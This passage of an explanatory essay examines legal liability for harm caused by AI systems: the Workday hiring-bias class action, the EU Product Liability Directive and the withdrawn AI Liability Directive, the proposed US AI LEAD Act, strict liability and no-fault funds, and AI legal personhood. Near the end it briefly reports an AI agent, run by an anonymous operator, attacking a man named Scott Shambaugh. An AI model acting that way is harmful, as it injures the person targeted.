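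The case is now about whether the applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify a class that could include millions. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to disband the age group, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports. Workday argues that every customer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that most have never used one of the three features in dispute. The argument has some force, since a feature that an employer never switched on cannot have rejected that employer's applicants. But accepting it would also make suppliers with more customers and more settings harder to sue, because few rejected applicants can afford a case of their own.

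Lin plans to hear the question in March 2027. Workday may also eventually win on the age claim, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

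### The EU's product rules

Claimants can also turn to product liability, under which the maker of a defective product generally has to pay if the product injures someone, even if the maker took care. These rules have mostly not covered software. Haykel reports that American courts typically treat standalone software as a service, and IMDA notes that Singapore's product liability law does not cover losses from AI.

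The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Three sets of provisions make proving these easier when several firms were involved.

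A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Second, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut the presumption. A patient who couldn't explain how a model reached its score might still win by showing that it often goes wrong on files like his.

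Under the directive, the maker of the finished product, the maker of a defective component and anyone who substantially modifies the product can be jointly and severally liable. None of them can limit by contract what it owes the injured person. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that come from updates or from learning while the product is under their control. This would greatly weaken the excuse of Matthias's lift manufacturer, which said that its lift had changed its own settings. The manufacturer could still argue that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defence.

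Each member state has to write these rules into its own law, and the deadline was also 9 December 2026. If a government is late, an injured person cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not for financial loss alone or for discrimination. It applies to companies that make or supply products, so the patient cannot use it against an insurer that only uses a supplier's tool. It is also uncertain whether a court would call a claims tool unsafe because it wrongly marked a claim for refusal. The directive is much better suited to harm from a faulty medical device.

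A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of these gaps. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, saying it did not expect an agreement.

| | Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be liable | Makers, importers and some other suppliers | Anyone at fault, including an organisation that only used the system |
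| Which losses | Injury, property and personal data | Whatever national law on fault compensates |
| Does the claimant have to show fault? | No | Yes |
| Help with evidence | Disclosure once the claim is plausible | Disclosure about high-risk systems |
| Help with causation | A presumption if proof is excessively difficult | A presumption that the fault affected what the system produced |

The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive hurt rejected job applicants and borrowers the most. Their losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, but the proposal would have given them a right to evidence because recruitment and credit scoring are high-risk uses. The insurer's patient lost less, because the AI Act probably doesn't class the insurer's tool as high-risk. He would have got the presumption of causation only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

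### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI in the United States. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its product. It would also be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken all possible care. Claimants could recover for injury, financial loss and damage to their reputation, a wider range than they can recover for in Europe. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened.

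The bill's part on contracts looks good for the patient because it would stop developers from enforcing terms that waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that their AI systems cause. The bill does not define "unreasonably". A cap of $30,000 on a developer's share of a $5 million loss looks unreasonable, but the developer could reply that it charged only $30,000 and would have charged far more to insure its customer.

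A deployer, such as the insurer, would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. If the developer is before the court and can pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that had done neither. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, that deployer would be liable in its place and could claim the money back.

That protects a small shop that bought a chatbot in good faith. But the insurer used its scoring tool as the supplier intended, and caused harm by choosing the cut-off and giving one doctor 400 refusals a day. The bill is written around defective products, so it does little to address harm from a working product in a badly run organisation. The court would dismiss the insurer from the federal claim, and the patient would have to sue it separately under state law.

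The rule on shared fault is also confusing. A developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm would be "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion that each one caused. That is in effect several liability, so if one of them went bankrupt, the claimant could lose the share that party owed.

Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Like Hawley's bill on AI agents, it will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it.

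### When everybody took care

Negligence law provides no compensation when every firm was careful and an agent still caused harm. IMDA's group thought this could happen in Alice's case. The cloud company would then bear its own loss, even though it had sound security and no agreement with the firms behind the agent.

Some members replied that everybody knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen the risk. Taken literally, this argument would make every harm foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement meaningless. It is more persuasive for choices such as letting an agent act overnight without approval, where the likely kinds of harm are easier to list.

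The group also discussed strict liability, which does not depend on fault. The law could let the victim claim from any of several defined parties, such as the model developer, the firm that built the agent and the deployer, who would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. It could instead name one firm to pay first. Opponents worried that companies would face unlimited liability for harms that spread unpredictably, and that careful and careless firms would be treated alike. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times opinion piece on the paper, concludes that firms would lose their incentive to test.

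This last objection seems wrong, because a firm that has to pay for every accident still has a reason to test. Preventing accidents saves it money, and it would pay less when the group divided the cost. The worry about unlimited bills is stronger. IMDA's group considered caps, and also considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers.

Most members thought ordinary law could deal with many cases, though proving them would be hard and expensive. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the paper makes no recommendations, so it is better evidence of where lawyers disagree than of what Singapore will do.

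Haykel describes two alternatives that depend less on lawsuits. A government could give companies immunity in return for audits and openness, or set up a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly. Immunity alone would leave the patient with nothing, so it would have to be combined with a fund. A fund would pay him without establishing who was at fault, which might be enough if he mainly needs money, but if he also wants to know who set the cut-off, he would need another way to find out.

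### Should the AI system be a defendant?

A more radical answer is to make the AI system itself a legal person that people can sue, as they can sue a company. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that this does not require believing that the system is conscious. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant or impose separately, so an AI system might face sanctions without having the right to vote.

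Leibo and colleagues base their model on maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship directly and have it arrested. If nobody comes forward to defend the ship, the court can sell it to pay the claim. Ships can do great damage, and their owners may be far away or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms somebody, there is no living owner to sue, but a court could seize its money or shut down its software.

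The main objection to making an AI agent a legal person is that its owners would use it to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned of this in 2017, when the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Suppose that the insurer made its scoring tool a legal person with $1,000 in the bank. The patient could sue the tool and win, but the insurer could refuse to pay anything beyond the $1,000 because the judgment was against the tool. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and legal personhood would make that argument correct.

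The comparison with ships also has a weak point. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and its owner wants it back, but a copy of an AI agent may be worth nothing, and the owner can start another. A law could require each agent to hold capital or insurance, but somebody would have to pay for it, and the state could just as well require whoever pays to insure the agent without making the agent a legal person.

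Leibo and colleagues could reply that they propose personhood chiefly for agents that have no owner, or whose owner nobody can find. In those cases, they could say, personhood shields nobody from liability, and a limited defendant is better than none. The proposal would be safer if the agent's liability were always additional to that of any person or company behind it, so an owner who turned up later would still have to pay. But an owner who can't be found may still exist, as the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did. If Shambaugh had been able to sue the agent, he might have won a judgment against a program with no assets, and the operator would have had one more reason to stay hidden.
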